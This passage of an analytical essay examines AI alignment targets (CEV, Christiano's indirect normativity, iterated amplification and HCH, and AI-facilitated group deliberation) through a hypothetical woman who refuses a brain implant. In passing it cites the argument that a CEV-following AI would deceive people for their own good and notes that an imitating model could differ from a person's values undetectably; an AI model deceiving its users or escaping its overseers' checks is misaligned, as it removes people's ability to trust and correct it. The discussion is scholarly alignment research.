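the expected value of U on the supposition that the AI performs a. The formula leaves two things undefined. One is what it means to suppose that the AI performs a, which is a question for decision theory. The other is "idealised reflection", and Christiano set out to replace that phrase with a mathematical definition. He aimed for a goal that was merely "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without any restrictions and the result would not obviously be a catastrophe.

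The definition has four parts:

1. Take detailed data about one person's brain and define H as the mathematical model that best explains the data. In principle, an exhaustive search through possible models would find it.
2. Define T as an idealised computer with unlimited memory and practically unlimited time, which H can program.
3. Consider what would happen if H worked with T for as long as she liked, thinking about what would be good.
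4. Take her final output as fixing the AI's utility, a number that the AI tries to make as high as possible.

In the simplest case, her output is a rule for scoring possible worlds. But Christiano let her determine the score however she chose, for instance by simulating the AI and rewarding it for becoming a different kind of system.

Nobody carries out these steps. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares the result to the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is easy to define but impossible in practice to count. The AI would reason about U as a mathematician can reason about that number, by proving or guessing things about it. If people can predict that the modelled person would condemn torture, a capable AI should be able to predict it too, and so avoid torture without running the model.

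One critic argued that this was too optimistic. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a short code that identifies the data without revealing it, and an instruction to recover the data by trying every possibility. It would define the same U, and people would still expect torture to score badly, but an AI with only the formal definition could not work that out. Christiano answered that the AI could use people's models of one another, or simply ask people. This helps only if the AI already understands people fairly well, and the definition was meant to avoid relying on that.

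### What the simulated person might do

The scheme could feel like solitary confinement to the person inside it. A critic asked readers to imagine being kidnapped, put in a box and ordered to spend the rest of their lives on a moral question. After ten years, the critic argued, they might be mentally ill or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the computer makes the situation very different. The person would probably program a very pleasant place to live and work early on. She could also create company by copying herself, modelling other people, or simulating worlds like Earth and finding people there. She might later enhance herself or build AIs to help her.

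This reply would only partly reassure Ruth. The people she wants to share her life with are outside the simulation, and a simulated husband might seem to her either a stranger or a second victim. The plan to simulate whole Earths also raises a moral objection, because some of those worlds would contain terrible suffering. A decent person might refuse to run them, even to finish her task.

She must also design a society, keep it productive and keep both it and herself from drifting towards values she would now reject. Critics thought this was far too much for one person. Early choices affect later ones, so a small accident in the first year could lead to a very different utility function at the end. She might also never finish, because a person with complete control of her surroundings could begin by creating an attractive companion and end by stimulating herself with pleasure indefinitely.

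Christiano accepted that her values might change in other ways. She would soon realise that no real place contains infinitely powerful computers, so she must be hypothetical. He said that making this discovery would change his own views on whether hypothetical people matter morally. If she came to think that she and her companions counted as much as anyone, she might tell the AI to serve them instead of the people outside.

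Someone has to decide what the model of the deliberator leaves out, and those decisions change her before she begins to think. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out, but the capacity to be hungry may be part of what makes people sympathise with others. Someone also has to decide how long she deliberates. The paper argues that these seemingly technical decisions are ethical ones, and that few people have any intuition about how long a simulation should run.

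A modeller who left out hunger, fatigue and ageing, perhaps to simplify the mathematics, would remove some of the limits Ruth wants to live within. Having her deliberate for centuries would also take her past the human lifespan, so the modeller would have enhanced her before she touched the computer. A life of a thousand years is one of Agar's clear examples of radical enhancement.

### The later version and its ordinary people

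In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation, published a report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell its overseers honestly what it knows even when they cannot check. The report included a new way to define an AI's utility that no longer used the person with the infinite computer.

The new definition starts from someone living now and considers futures in which the AI protects people while they go on living and thinking. That person can delegate the evaluation to someone in such a future, who can delegate it again, until someone gives the final answer. Each of them says only what she wants her own future to be like. If the AI cannot give the people in one future what they want, that counts against the choices that led there, and the AI looks for better ones.

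Christiano gave two main reasons for the change. The more important was that an AI might become able to gain power without being able to reason about anything as abstract as U. The new definition relies on predictions about how ordinary people behave and what is likely to happen, which such an AI should find easy. The other reason, which he called more minor, bears directly on Ruth. The 2012 version consulted hypothetical people very unlike real ones, and these people might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. Very alien humans worried him because they would be hard for an AI to predict, might behave strangely, and would be harder to satisfy by cautious means such as keeping their options open. Ideally, nobody in the chain could tell that she was helping to define a utility function.

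This suits Ruth much better. A chain that begins with her would run through later Ruths, each with somewhat more experience. It would include an enhanced person only if one of the Ruths accepted the implant or chose to hand the decision to someone who had. The definition also allows the decision to pass to a digital process that models hypothetical people, but only if she chose to hand it over.

The weak point is that people tend to prefer the future they are in. Christiano acknowledged that someone who grew wiser might realise that a past decision was bad but not report it, because the AI could then choose a different path on which she would never exist. If one chain leads to an enhanced Ruth and another to an unenhanced one, each would have a motive to defend her own history. Both would answer sincerely if asked, but we would have no way to choose between their answers, which is the same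 problem we found with using regret.

### Applying the five tests

The removal test gives a clear result for CEV. If someone removed the added neurons from the extrapolated Ruth, she would lose the abilities they gave her but keep some of what she had learned with them. For the simulated Ruth, the result changes over time. On the first day, switching off the computer would leave her as she was, but once she had rewritten the model of her own brain, there would be nothing separate to switch off.

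She also begins by consulting the computer, as the real Ruth would consult a book, and she can test its programs on problems whose answers she knows. The computer is not yet part of how she thinks, according to the integration test. The extrapolated Ruth uses her new neurons in every thought, including any thought about whether they are reliable. CEV's definition does not include a period for her to check them, although a careful dynamic could.

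Yudkowsky's measure of distance is close to the comprehension test, so a version of CEV that allowed only short and medium distances would mostly pass that test. Even then, Ruth would not get to examine the reasoning. Yudkowsky thought CEV would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning, because they ought to invent their own philosophies. In Christiano's 2012 scheme there may be no reasoning to display, because the AI predicts roughly where the deliberation would end without running it. The centuries of argument that supposedly justify the verdict never take place, so Ruth could not follow them.

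Both schemes can change what the deliberator wants for its own sake. CEV does this deliberately and partly in directions she already favours, which is the least objectionable way to do it. In the simulation, any change depends on her circumstances. A person who lives for centuries among copies of herself will probably come to care about different things, and nothing in the scheme requires that her earlier self would have approved of the change.

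The fear of danger mostly disappears as a reason to refuse consent, because changing a model doesn't require brain surgery. Ruth's attachment to limits counts against both the extra neurons in CEV and the extra centuries in the simulation. Her wish for a shared life counts against the simulation, which takes her away from her family. It has less force against CEV, which extrapolates her family along with her, though she could reply that the people she would then share her life with would no longer quite be her family.

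### Could a simulated Ruth decline?

CEV enhances people by definition, and a person can avoid this only if the clause about extrapolating people as they wish applies early enough. Christiano's scheme seems to respect a refusal. Suppose the modellers simulate Ruth carefully enough that she gets tired, ages, and lives to about ninety. They give her the computer and tell her she may improve herself or not. If she then chooses enhancement, a defender could say that she made the decision herself and the designers did not prejudge it.

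The circumstances make that decision hard to interpret. Two of her three reasons no longer apply, because nothing threatens her body and her family is not there. She also knows that an AI will act on her output, perhaps across the whole future, and that a mistake could be disastrous. A conscientious person in that position might accept an enhancement she disliked, as a doctor who hates stimulants might take one during an emergency. Her acceptance would show what she would do when a great deal depended on her thinking well, but the actual Ruth is deciding about her own life, with nobody else's future at stake.

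If Ruth declines enhancement, she may not be able to do the job. Critics of the 2012 proposal pointed out that it needs a person above some threshold of intelligence, and that nobody knows whether a reasonably intelligent human is above it. Ruth is not a logician, and to turn "what is good" into a utility function that an AI can safely maximise, she would have to solve problems that defeat specialists. Even forty years of study might not be enough. She could have fresh copies of herself continue from her notes, each living an ordinary life, as scholars have always built on their predecessors' work. This would keep each copy within human limits, though the last might inherit a theory that the first could not have learned in a lifetime.

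She could also build AIs or enhance some of the copies, and let them do the difficult parts, but she would then be approving work she could not check. If even one copy accepted enhancement and the others refused, that copy would soon be doing most of the thinking, and a group of mostly unenhanced Ruths could end up issuing its verdict.

Her best option may be a very short answer that tells the AI to do what living people want, ask them when important choices arise, and let each of them decide about their own body and mind. Christiano has recommended something close to this. He thinks a model of a person is too crude to contain her values directly, and should be used to point the AI towards simple instructions that can be given even from within a simulation, such as asking people when the time comes. An unenhanced Ruth could arrive at that answer in an afternoon. She would still need help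 stating it formally, since "ask people" leaves open which people and how, but she would not need help deciding what matters.

A simulated person could refuse to reflect. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* liked Christiano's design because it assumes little about the nature of ethics, but also raised the case of people whose social surroundings make them want to freeze their moral views against further reflection. Such a person could submit her present opinions immediately. They would count under the definition, and the AI would be bound by the kind of unexamined preference that idealised judgment was supposed to improve on. To avoid this, designers would choose a more reflective subject or require a minimum period of thought. Either way, they would be deciding which refusals count, and someone as attached to ordinary limits as Ruth might never be their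 first choice.

So a simulated Ruth can decline enhancement and still produce something the AI can use, if she is allowed to answer by handing most decisions back. But if the task requires her to work out the whole of what is good, she would probably fail without enhancement, and calling it optional would be misleading.

### Alignment targets in 2026

Like CEV, several papers from 2026 treat present preferences as unreliable, but they do not use its extrapolated person. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that CEV is still "volitional all the way down", because its standard of correctness remains what humanity would want, and nobody can apply it without first solving the whole extrapolation problem. They propose instead that an AI should be as competent as possible within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They point out that CEV already presupposes accuracy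 and competence, since "knew more" and "thought faster" supply them.

That observation suggests a way around Ruth's problem. CEV puts the extra knowledge and ability into a model of the person, whereas Kazeev and Phan require them of the AI, so nobody has to upgrade Ruth, even in theory. The AI would tell her accurately what the trials found, and it could not exaggerate the benefits to get her to accept, even if she would be happier afterwards, because their proposal rules out deception for a person's own good. An AI that followed CEV, they say, would deceive people if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve. Ruth's attachment to limits would presumably fall into what they call legitimate value tradeoffs, where no outside benchmark shows one side to be correct, and the AI would help her live by that attachment.

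In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) treat CEV as a historical forerunner of their own aim, AI that actively supports human flourishing. They do not assume that flourishing can be extrapolated to a single coherent endpoint, and they expect many people and institutions to pursue different goals. They distinguish guidance that a user has authorised, such as help in acting on her deeper aims, from guidance that others define or enforce on her behalf. By that standard, CEV's upgrades would count as imposed. Ruth might well authorise an AI to remind her of her values when an advertisement for implants tempted her, but refuse one that worked towards the values she would have after getting an implant.

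Unlike CEV, neither proposal specifies what an AI should do about decisions that people cannot make separately, such as how much of the future to set aside for enhanced minds. Targets also change. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) denies that human values define a unique and static target. It treats choosing a target, finding out what people want, and dealing with a change in the target as separate problems. Ruth could face the last of these without being simulated. If she changed her mind and had the implant, her assistant would be serving a woman with different values, and someone would have to decide whether her earlier instructions still applied.

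## Does iterated amplification enhance the human, or only surround her with help?

CEV and Christiano's 2012 simulation both rely on the judgment of a person who has gained something Ruth might refuse, either extra neurons or centuries of additional time. Iterated amplification seems to avoid this because it improves the human's helpers and leaves her unchanged. If that is all it does, Ruth has little to object to, since she has never minded asking for help.

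### How the loop works

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, wanted to train AI systems for tasks that no single person can perform or judge, such as designing a city's transit system. In their method a person, H, works with several copies of the current model, X. One round goes as follows:

1. H receives a question and thinks of a sub-question that would help her answer it.
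2. X answers the sub-question, and H asks more in the light of what she has learned.
3. H combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts X so that it gives H's final answer straight away, without H or the sub-questions.
5. The improved X becomes H's helper, and the round starts again.

The fourth step, distillation, compresses the work of a person, H, and her helpers into a single model, X. At first X answers at random, so H gets only as far as she could alone, and X learns to copy her simplest answers. She can then answer slightly harder questions by breaking them into simple parts, and X learns those answers too. At every stage, H and her helpers need to be only a little better than X alone.

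In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program took the place of the human, H, and split up mathematical puzzles with known solutions. To find where a card ends up after twenty identical shuffles, for example, it could ask where the card is after ten, and then where a card starting from that position would be after ten more. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of worked examples. So the loop can work when questions split cleanly into smaller ones. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can split up interesting real-world questions.

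No external measure defines a good transit system, whereas a shuffled card has a definite position. Someone has to decide how to compare the benefits of two designs and which risks are acceptable. In iterated amplification, H makes these value judgments when she combines the replies, and the hope is that X learns them along with everything else. If H is Ruth, her values enter mainly when she chooses what to ask and decides what to conclude from the replies.

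### Hugh and his copies

Each round of the loop produces a better helper for the next. HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealised picture of where this might lead. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano imagined a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine himself. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end.

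Nobody could build the endless version, so Christiano also defined variants that start from a real algorithm or market. One uses a prediction algorithm's forecast of what a person would say after consulting that same forecast. Another uses a reinforcement learner that tries to get the best evaluation from a person who can consult it, and a third uses a market's prediction of what she will say. None of them can be more capable than the algorithm or market it starts from. A commenter on Christiano's post added that even these can only be approached, because the exact version of the first would take infinitely many rounds of training.

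HCH also has a weak and a strong form. In weak HCH, a copy asks a question, receives an answer, and has no further contact with the helper who wrote it. In strong HCH, she can return to the same helper, put one helper in touch with another, and use a shared memory. Strong HCH can therefore, in principle, run any computer program, which is a problem when the copies don't understand the program they are running.

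Christiano called HCH the best way he knew to specify precisely "a human's enlightened judgment", though he said it had plenty of problems. "Enlightened judgment" here means idealised judgment, and HCH requires no change to the human. He also admitted that a more guarded human makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests, and he did not know whether a prudent person could make it both capable and faithful to her judgment. If Ruth were guarded, she might reject every reply she could not check herself. She would get further if she were unguarded, but partly by relying on conclusions she had taken on trust.

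### Eleven thousand Ruths

Suppose each copy of Ruth has one hour and asks ten sub-questions, and the questions go four levels deep. The copy at the top consults 10 others, who consult 100, who consult 1,000, who consult 10,000. The copies at the bottom answer unaided. The total is

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,111 copies.

Together the copies work 11,111 hours, or about 5.6 working years at 2,000 hours a year, yet no copy thinks for more than an hour. A fifth level would raise the total to about 56 working years, longer than most careers.

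An hour gives a copy with ten sub-questions only six minutes for each, including the time to think of it, write it down, read the reply and decide what it means. Information is also lost on the way up. If every reply is a page long, the top copy has only ten pages on the work of the other 11,110 copies.

Suppose the top copy is now asked, "Should Ruth's refusal of the implant stand?" The tree is well suited to checking her belief that the implant is dangerous. One copy can ask about infections and another about long-term users, and the copies below them can each read a single trial report. The top copy receives a good summary and drops the belief, just as Ruth would if she read the trials herself.

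Her attachment to ordinary limits could fare much worse:

- The top copy asks, "How much would Ruth lose if she gave up living within ordinary human limits?"
- The copy who receives this asks, "What does living within ordinary limits do for a person?"
- The reply lists humility, pride in what she achieves, and fellow feeling with other people.
- Further copies ask whether people with implants can have these things, and find that most of them do.
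- The answer "She would lose very little" goes back to the top.

Each reply is reasonable, and each comes from a copy of Ruth. But the second question was about limits as a means to other goods, and Ruth values them for their own sake. The copies further down never saw the original question, so they could not correct the mistake. The top copy's wording had already contributed to the problem, because "how much would she lose" treats a value as a loss to weigh against the benefits of a better memory.

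Adding up the helpers' separate reports could miss Ruth's wish for a shared life. Suppose a copy is asked how the implant would affect her relationships, and it assigns one helper to her husband, another to her sister and eight to her friends. They might report that her marriage would be fine, that she would phone her sister every two weeks instead of every week, and that two friends would drift away. Each loss looks small beside the gain in memory, and so does their total. But Ruth wants one life that includes all these people and in which nobody has to slow down for anybody else, and no helper was asked how the implant would affect that.

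The top copy might catch both errors. She is Ruth, so when she reads that she would lose very little, she may think her helpers have missed the point. She could then set the reply aside and answer that part of the question herself, which takes no expertise. Christiano has warned about a related mistake. If the copies work out a representation of someone's values and then ask which behaviour is best according to those values, they may leave that person out. He recommends asking what to do given a best guess about her values, because the answer can be to check with her.

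Still, the top copy has only a few minutes to notice the omission, and how arguments are selected may work against her. Copies pass on what strikes them as important, so a memorable argument is more likely to reach the top than a dull one, whether or not it is correct. A tree with thousands of copies also produces many arguments. A copy near the bottom might think of a brilliant case for the implant, and several others might repeat it on the way up. Ruth's attachment to her limits may have no argument behind it, so the copy who reports it can only write that she has it.

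### Is a tree the same as thinking for a long time?

Supporters often describe HCH as a substitute for one person thinking for a very long time. Someone buying a house could spend years visiting every neighbourhood in every city that appeals to her. With enough copies of herself, she could send one to check the schools in each neighbourhood and another to check the prices, have others form an overall view of each place, and then compare the best ones. The result might be as good, even though each copy would see only a little of the evidence.

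They also argue that enough ordinary thought could replace greater intelligence. In one version, a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than three centuries, in 2,000 years. If each drop of 20 points multiplies the time needed by 100, someone with an IQ of 120 would need 2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 years, or two billion. The numbers are guesses, and the argument assumes that a person of ordinary intelligence can eventually make every step. But if it is right, a scheme can add more copies of Ruth and never has to upgrade her mind.

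Yudkowsky disputed this in 2018, in an exchange with Christiano published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagined copies who each live for one day, start it knowing arithmetic, and could learn algebra by evening. He asked how any number of them could invent an advanced optimisation method that requires really understanding calculus. He expected them either to fail or to carry out, step by step, a program that none of them understood.

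Yudkowsky called the second possibility a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols so well that the room gives fluent replies. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the whole room understands Chinese and the man does not, the man cannot make it order the food he likes. A tree of Ruths could be in the same position. If together they carry out reasoning that no single copy understands, none of them can tell when to object, and Ruth's values do not control the verdict.

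In his replies, Christiano denied relying on the idea that a whole inherits good aims from its parts. He thought harmful behaviour comes from particular optimisation pressures, and hoped to combine copies in ways that improved their abilities without introducing such pressures. He granted that well-meaning copies could still carry out a harmful optimisation. He also agreed that amplification does no better than letting the human think for an arbitrarily long time, but this didn't trouble him because he expected people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each had only a short time.

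Another objection is that hard problems require a thinker to go back and forth between questions and answers many times. Suppose that each answer improves her grasp of a problem by a fraction c, because understanding it better lets her ask a better question next. After t answers, her grasp has grown by a factor of

(1 + c)^t.

A copy who receives ten excellent answers, each of which improves her by 10%, reaches 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times her starting level. Someone thinking alone might improve by only 1% per question, because she has to work out the answers herself, but after a thousand questions she reaches 1.01^1000, or about 21,000 times her starting level. The model is crude, and strong HCH weakens the objection, since one copy can continue another's work. But the second copy can use only what the first wrote down, and many skills and hunches that come from long practice are hard to put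 in a message.

The copies' short lives are an advantage for Ruth's question, because each copy begins with her present values and stops within the hour, before those values have time to drift as they might over centuries of simulation. But some of what could properly change Ruth's mind takes years to learn. She might find at seventy that her limits had become a burden, or that they mattered to her more than ever. No copy in the tree lives long enough to discover this, even though together the copies work for 5.6 years.

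### What happened when people tried it

Christiano hoped to settle his disagreement with Yudkowsky by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and testing them. The research organisation Ought tested the underlying idea, factored cognition, which means dividing a difficult problem among people who each see only a small part of it.

Ought (2020) reported an experiment in which an expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and each sub-claim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations as evidence against the sub-claims. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. If they rejected any step, the whole argument failed.

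Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 such arguments. Judges who saw only the main claim were guessing. With sub-claims and quotations, the method classified 69% of the claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true ones and 1 of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose the cut-offs for accepting a step after seeing the results, and other settings brought accuracy down to 55%. The results did not clearly show whether two layers of argument were better than one.

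The mistakes resemble what could happen to Ruth's reasons. One false claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. Its sub-claims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see it spreading. Judges found these steps plausible, but the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotations, and there was no sentence to quote. Ought examined the errors under one setting and found that judges had overlooked missing evidence in 8 of the 9 false claims that got through. The helpers who asked what limits are good for left a similar gap.

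Some true claims failed because their evidence was spread too thinly. A reviewer can show admiration for a film through two paragraphs of description without stating it, and no short quotation would convey it. Ruth's attachment to ordinary limits may be similar. Someone who had known her for years could recognise it from many small choices, though no single choice would persuade a stranger.

In another of the organisation's experiments, people took turns working on programming puzzles, each spending a few minutes before passing their notes to the next person. According to a critic who had heard from a participant, people spent most of their turn catching up, and progress rarely accumulated. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone. This is weak evidence against a tree of Ruths, because the participants were strangers with a few minutes each, while the Ruths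 would be copies of one person with an hour each. Copies would at least understand one another's shorthand, but they would also share blind spots.

Language models have since changed the division of labour, because a model can now both propose the sub-questions and answer most of them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check whether sentences written by an AI were accurate. Their model split each sentence into claims, searched for evidence, and gave a judgment. Over 1,918 sentences, it was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of unaided people. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the people did better, by 71.3% to 60.5%.

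Accuracy rose to 91.3% under the best arrangement, which used the model's judgment where the model was confident and people's judgment elsewhere, and showed those people only the evidence the model had found. When people also saw the model's verdict and its confidence, they relied on the model too much. As they gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping. In weak HCH, helpers return finished answers, which is closer to the kind of help that caused over-reliance. A top copy might do better if her helpers sent her their evidence and let her draw the conclusions, but she could not read much of it in an hour.

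In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested decomposition more directly. They gave people tasks such as spotting unsafe plans and deceptive answers. In one condition, a model divided each task into parts, filled in the answers it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. With this help, the accuracy of three-person committees rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but on questions the model got wrong when working alone, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions about culture, the model filled in 96% of the parts and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so people mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not show that the help caused the differences.

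If the same pattern holds for values, Ruth, with this kind of help, will correct the fewest errors when the model has misunderstood what she cares about, which is when a human in the loop does the most good.

People can still contribute when they can't answer a whole question. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines judgments from separate specialists on tasks that exceed any one expert's ability. It uses complementary labels, which rule out a wrong answer without supplying the right one, and shows how to estimate an AI's accuracy from them. A copy of Ruth could play a similar part. She may be unable to work out whether the refusal should stand but still recognise a reply that leaves out what she cares about, provided she sees enough of the argument to notice.

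### One copy, the whole tree and the trained model

By the five tests, no single copy of Ruth is enhanced. If someone removed her helpers, she would be the same except for her memory of ten replies. She consults the helpers without making them part of how she thinks, and because they are copies of her, she has a fair idea of how far to trust them. She can follow her own step in the reasoning, and her values have little time to change in an hour. None of her reasons for refusing the implant applies to working with ten helpers for an hour.

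The tree is harder to classify. By the removal test, its ability belongs to the helpers, since without them only one Ruth with one hour remains. There is no obvious person to apply the integration test to, because every copy above the bottom level depends on others and nobody in the tree is in a position to vouch for the whole.

Whether the tree passes the comprehension test depends on its size. If Ruth spent six minutes on each of the 11,110 replies, she could read them all in 1,111 hours, or nearly seven months of tedious full-time work. With one more level it would take 5.6 years, and with two more, 56. Even then, if Yudkowsky is right, she could check every message and still not understand the program that the copies were jointly carrying out.

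The value test, which compares what a person wants before and after the help, shows no change in any copy of her. Yet the copies' combined verdict can still leave out her attachment to limits, even though every copy shares it. So for a tree of copies, the test has to compare the verdict with the values of the person it is supposed to represent.

Ruth could reasonably say that her consent depends on what the designers do with the answer. She accepts that hospitals and universities know more than any one person, and she might welcome a report from 11,111 copies of herself in the same spirit. If the designers presented the report as her own considered judgment, she might object that no Ruth living within ordinary limits had reached it, because it would be the judgment of an organisation, even though everyone in it was her.

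Training then removes the copies. To save H's time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which sub-questions she would ask and how she would combine the replies, and use it in her place to generate most of the training data. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) likewise notes that a human need not take part every time. Once X has learned to give the final answers, it can reach them by methods quite unlike the decomposition used to train it. As X improves, it can also take over choosing the sub-questions and help weigh the replies, the two steps where Ruth's values were supposed to enter.

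The finished model contains no unenhanced Ruth whose thinking anyone could test, and no helpers who could be removed or integrated into her thinking. It also does not have to produce a record of messages for Ruth to spend seven months reading. After a hundred rounds with two sub-questions each, it would stand in for a team of about 2^100 people, which would produce more messages than anyone could read.

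Whether the model keeps her values depends on how well it imitates her. In the MIRI exchange, Yudkowsky agreed that a perfect imitation of a person would share her values, but he thought that imitating someone exactly was harder than outperforming her. A Go program that beats the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is easier to build than one whose games scholars cannot tell from his. A model that could imitate Ruth exactly would therefore probably be far more capable than she is. An imitation that merely seemed right to people could differ from her in ways they could not detect.

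Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not depend on it. He proposed having a smarter overseer check each model, using some insight into its reasoning. He hoped amplification itself would provide this overseer, either as a human with AI helpers or as a model trained to predict such a human. If Ruth wanted to know whether the imitation still cared about her limits, she would have to ask a system with much more assistance than she has, and she could not check its answer herself.

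## What does AI help do to living people who deliberate?

Iterated amplification starts with a human judge and ends with a trained model that can work without her, whereas an assisted long reflection would keep living people as the judges and give them AI helpers. Researchers have already observed how such help affects people in experiments where volunteers discussed policy, chose job candidates, gave away money and reconsidered moral judgments with an AI taking part.

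### Unenhanced people in a long reflection

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord promoted the idea of the long reflection. In a January 2026 piece for the research organisation Forethought, MacAskill described it as a stable state of the world in which humanity is safe from calamity and people debate what a good life is, to work out what the most flourishing society would be. He now regards it as one version of "viatopia", his word for a state that leaves humanity well placed to reach an excellent future, even though no one yet knows what that future looks like.

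This description fits a debate among people like Ruth and a debate among people with implants equally well. A mixed debate would be harder for her. If half the participants accepted implants in the first decade, their arguments might soon become too long or intricate for the other half, who would have to take the conclusions on trust, as Agar feared unenhanced scientists would. Ruth would still be free to speak, but she would have less and less to say that the others had not already considered. MacAskill wants a conception of viatopia specific enough to guide the transition to superintelligence, and it should probably specify the standing of people who refuse enhancement.

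Christiano's *decoupling deliberation from competition* bears more directly on whether Ruth would keep her influence. He uses "deliberation" to include thinking about what people want, learning from one another and settling disagreements. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, and it pushes people to become whatever wins. He would like AI systems to compete on people's behalf, protecting them and gathering influence for them to use later, while people deliberate without that pressure.

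Under this arrangement Ruth would not need an implant just to keep up. If her colleagues' implants made them richer or better at office politics, her AI could defend her interests against theirs, but it would not help her follow their arguments. Christiano counts advertising as competition and learning from others as deliberation, so an enhanced speaker who talked Ruth out of her refusal might be doing either. A commenter asked whether deliberation has progressed this far only because of competition. If so, unenhanced people who were sheltered from competition might get worse at reasoning, which would give enhanced people a reason to stop listening to them.

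The attention that deliberation demands could exclude Ruth even if nobody had an implant. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can already combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. Ruth might welcome one, as she might welcome a lawyer. But she would have to accept help to be heard, and the representative could speak for her only as well as it understood what she cares about.

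### Agreement and accuracy in groups

Much of the experimental work concerns groups. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
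2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts, from each person's opinion, how she would rank the drafts.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the statements that the group will see.
5. People vote and criticise the winning statement, the machine writes revised versions, and people vote again.

The third step resembles a small-scale version of coherent extrapolated volition, since a model predicts what each person would endorse. But the model bases its prediction on the person's current opinion, and the person can reject the result a few minutes later.

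According to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 5,734 UK residents took part in April and May 2023. The machine's statements won more approval than those of human mediators. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% of participants preferred them, where 50% would have meant no preference. Groups were also less divided afterwards. The first statements weighted minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them, and the revised statements gave them more weight than that. So if Ruth were the only one in her group to object to implants, her written criticism would probably have some effect.

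Agreement may be the wrong aim, however. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an objection from the critic Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to communicate on their own terms. He adds that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organised around reaching consensus. Ruth could join a group in endorsing the statement that adults should be free to choose implants after careful safety testing, even though it would leave out everything she thinks about living within ordinary limits.

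A task with a correct answer gives a better test of whether AI help improves reasoning. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, put 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each member saw only some of the facts, and these favoured a different candidate for each member, so the group had to pool what its members knew. In two of the three conditions, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and raised an alternative when the group agreed too quickly. The facilitator had no access to the candidates' ratings, so it had no way to determine the correct answer.

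All three members chose the right candidate in 15 of the 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%). With a facilitator, 26 of 46 groups did so (56.5%), whether it wrote to the whole group or privately to each member. That is a large gain from a short online chat, but its true size is uncertain because there were so few groups. Facilitated groups were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since only unanimous votes counted as correct, some of the gain may reflect a greater readiness to agree.

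This sort of help would be well suited to examining Ruth's belief that the implant is dangerous. Her husband may have read one trial report, her sister may know a long-term user, and a facilitator could get both to share what they know. It is less clear what this help would do for a question about values, where the group may not be missing any facts.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 879 people, in groups of three, held five-minute discussions about how to divide real donations, $7,200 in all, among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they changed some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they found the discussion more inclusive, although neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal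 participation. They also trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators had influenced the outcome.

The analysis of particular charities was exploratory, so the 5.5-point figure needs confirmation. The gap between what people felt and what happened would worry me more in a long reflection than it does for a single donation, because the same facilitator might run millions of discussions and lean the same way in each.

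Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, tested a lighter form of help that ended before the discussion began. 1,173 Americans, in 391 groups of three, discussed federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by police. Beforehand, some people spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

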